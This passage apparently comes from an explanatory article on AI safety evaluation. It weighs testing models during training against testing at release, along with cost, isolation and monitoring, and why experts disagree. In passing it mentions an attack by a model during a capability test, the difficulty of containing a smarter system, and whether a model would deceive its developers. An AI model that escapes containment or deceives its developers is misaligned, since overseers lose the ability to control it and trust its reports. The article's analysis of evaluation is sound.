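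But that attack happened during a capability test, which complicates the case for testing earlier. More tests create more chances for an accident, unless testers also isolate and monitor the models better. Chan thinks earlier testing, isolation and monitoring all help, but that none of them solves the basic problem. He told Axios that it is hard to build a box that is "secure against a thing that is much smarter than you".

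Testing during training would also cost more. If running a set of very long hacking tasks costs about $100,000, running it on ten versions of a model would cost about $1 million. Some of those versions would probably do badly because they hadn't yet learned to use tools, so a low score early in training would mean even less than usual.

Release still matters for misuse by strangers, because that is when millions of people get access. Hobbhahn's argument is much stronger for theft, and for models that might act on their own or speed up AI research inside a company. Companies could act on it without testing continuously, by running the cheapest tests throughout training and the full set before employees start using a model. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research would leave time for this. Outside testers could take part, since Charnock and colleagues'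 Level 1 already includes access to versions from earlier in training.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Some experts disagree because they are answering different questions. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) identifies six approaches to evaluating AI, each with its own goals, methods and research culture, and describes them as too isolated from one another. But researchers would disagree even if they understood each other perfectly, for four main reasons.

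Experts disagree partly because they have different threats in mind. Righetti's trial would provide good evidence about whether amateurs could make viruses with a model's help, but none about whether a model would deceive its developers. Real-world studies work well for threats like spam, where society can learn from early cases, but they work badly for a pandemic because the first case may be the disaster. People also disagree about how likely a disaster is. The 59 people in the February survey, who were selected for their concern about such risks, gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100.

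They also want tests to do different jobs. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. This test is very valuable for detecting danger, because without it developers might miss every dangerous model. But it is poor proof of safety, since a model that gets a clean result still has a 23% chance of being dangerous. Hobbhahn and Barnett could agree on all these numbers and still value the test differently. Hobbhahn compares evaluations to pandemic testing and treats them mainly as a source of information, while MIRI criticizes developers who use a clean result to justify going ahead.

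Expectations about the pace of progress matter most for slow, expensive tests. If a laboratory trial takes two months to run and six to publish, the models it tested are at least eight months old when the results are published. In that time, the length of the tasks that models can do would slightly more than double at METR's older estimate of progress, and grow almost fivefold at its newer estimate of a doubling about every 3.6 months. People who expect the slower rate can reasonably wait for a better trial, but those who expect the faster one will prefer quick tests, or safeguards that don't depend on a test result.

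Finally, the value of a test depends on what people would do without it. If companies would otherwise release models untested, even a mediocre test is an improvement. But if they would otherwise stop, or add strong safeguards to every new model, a test that finds no danger could make things worse by giving them a reason not to. MIRI would prefer that they stop. Without tests, Kapoor and Narayanan would still have evidence from real use, though some of it would arrive after the harm. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on computing power, which wouldn't require capability tests, though persuading governments to adopt it probably would.
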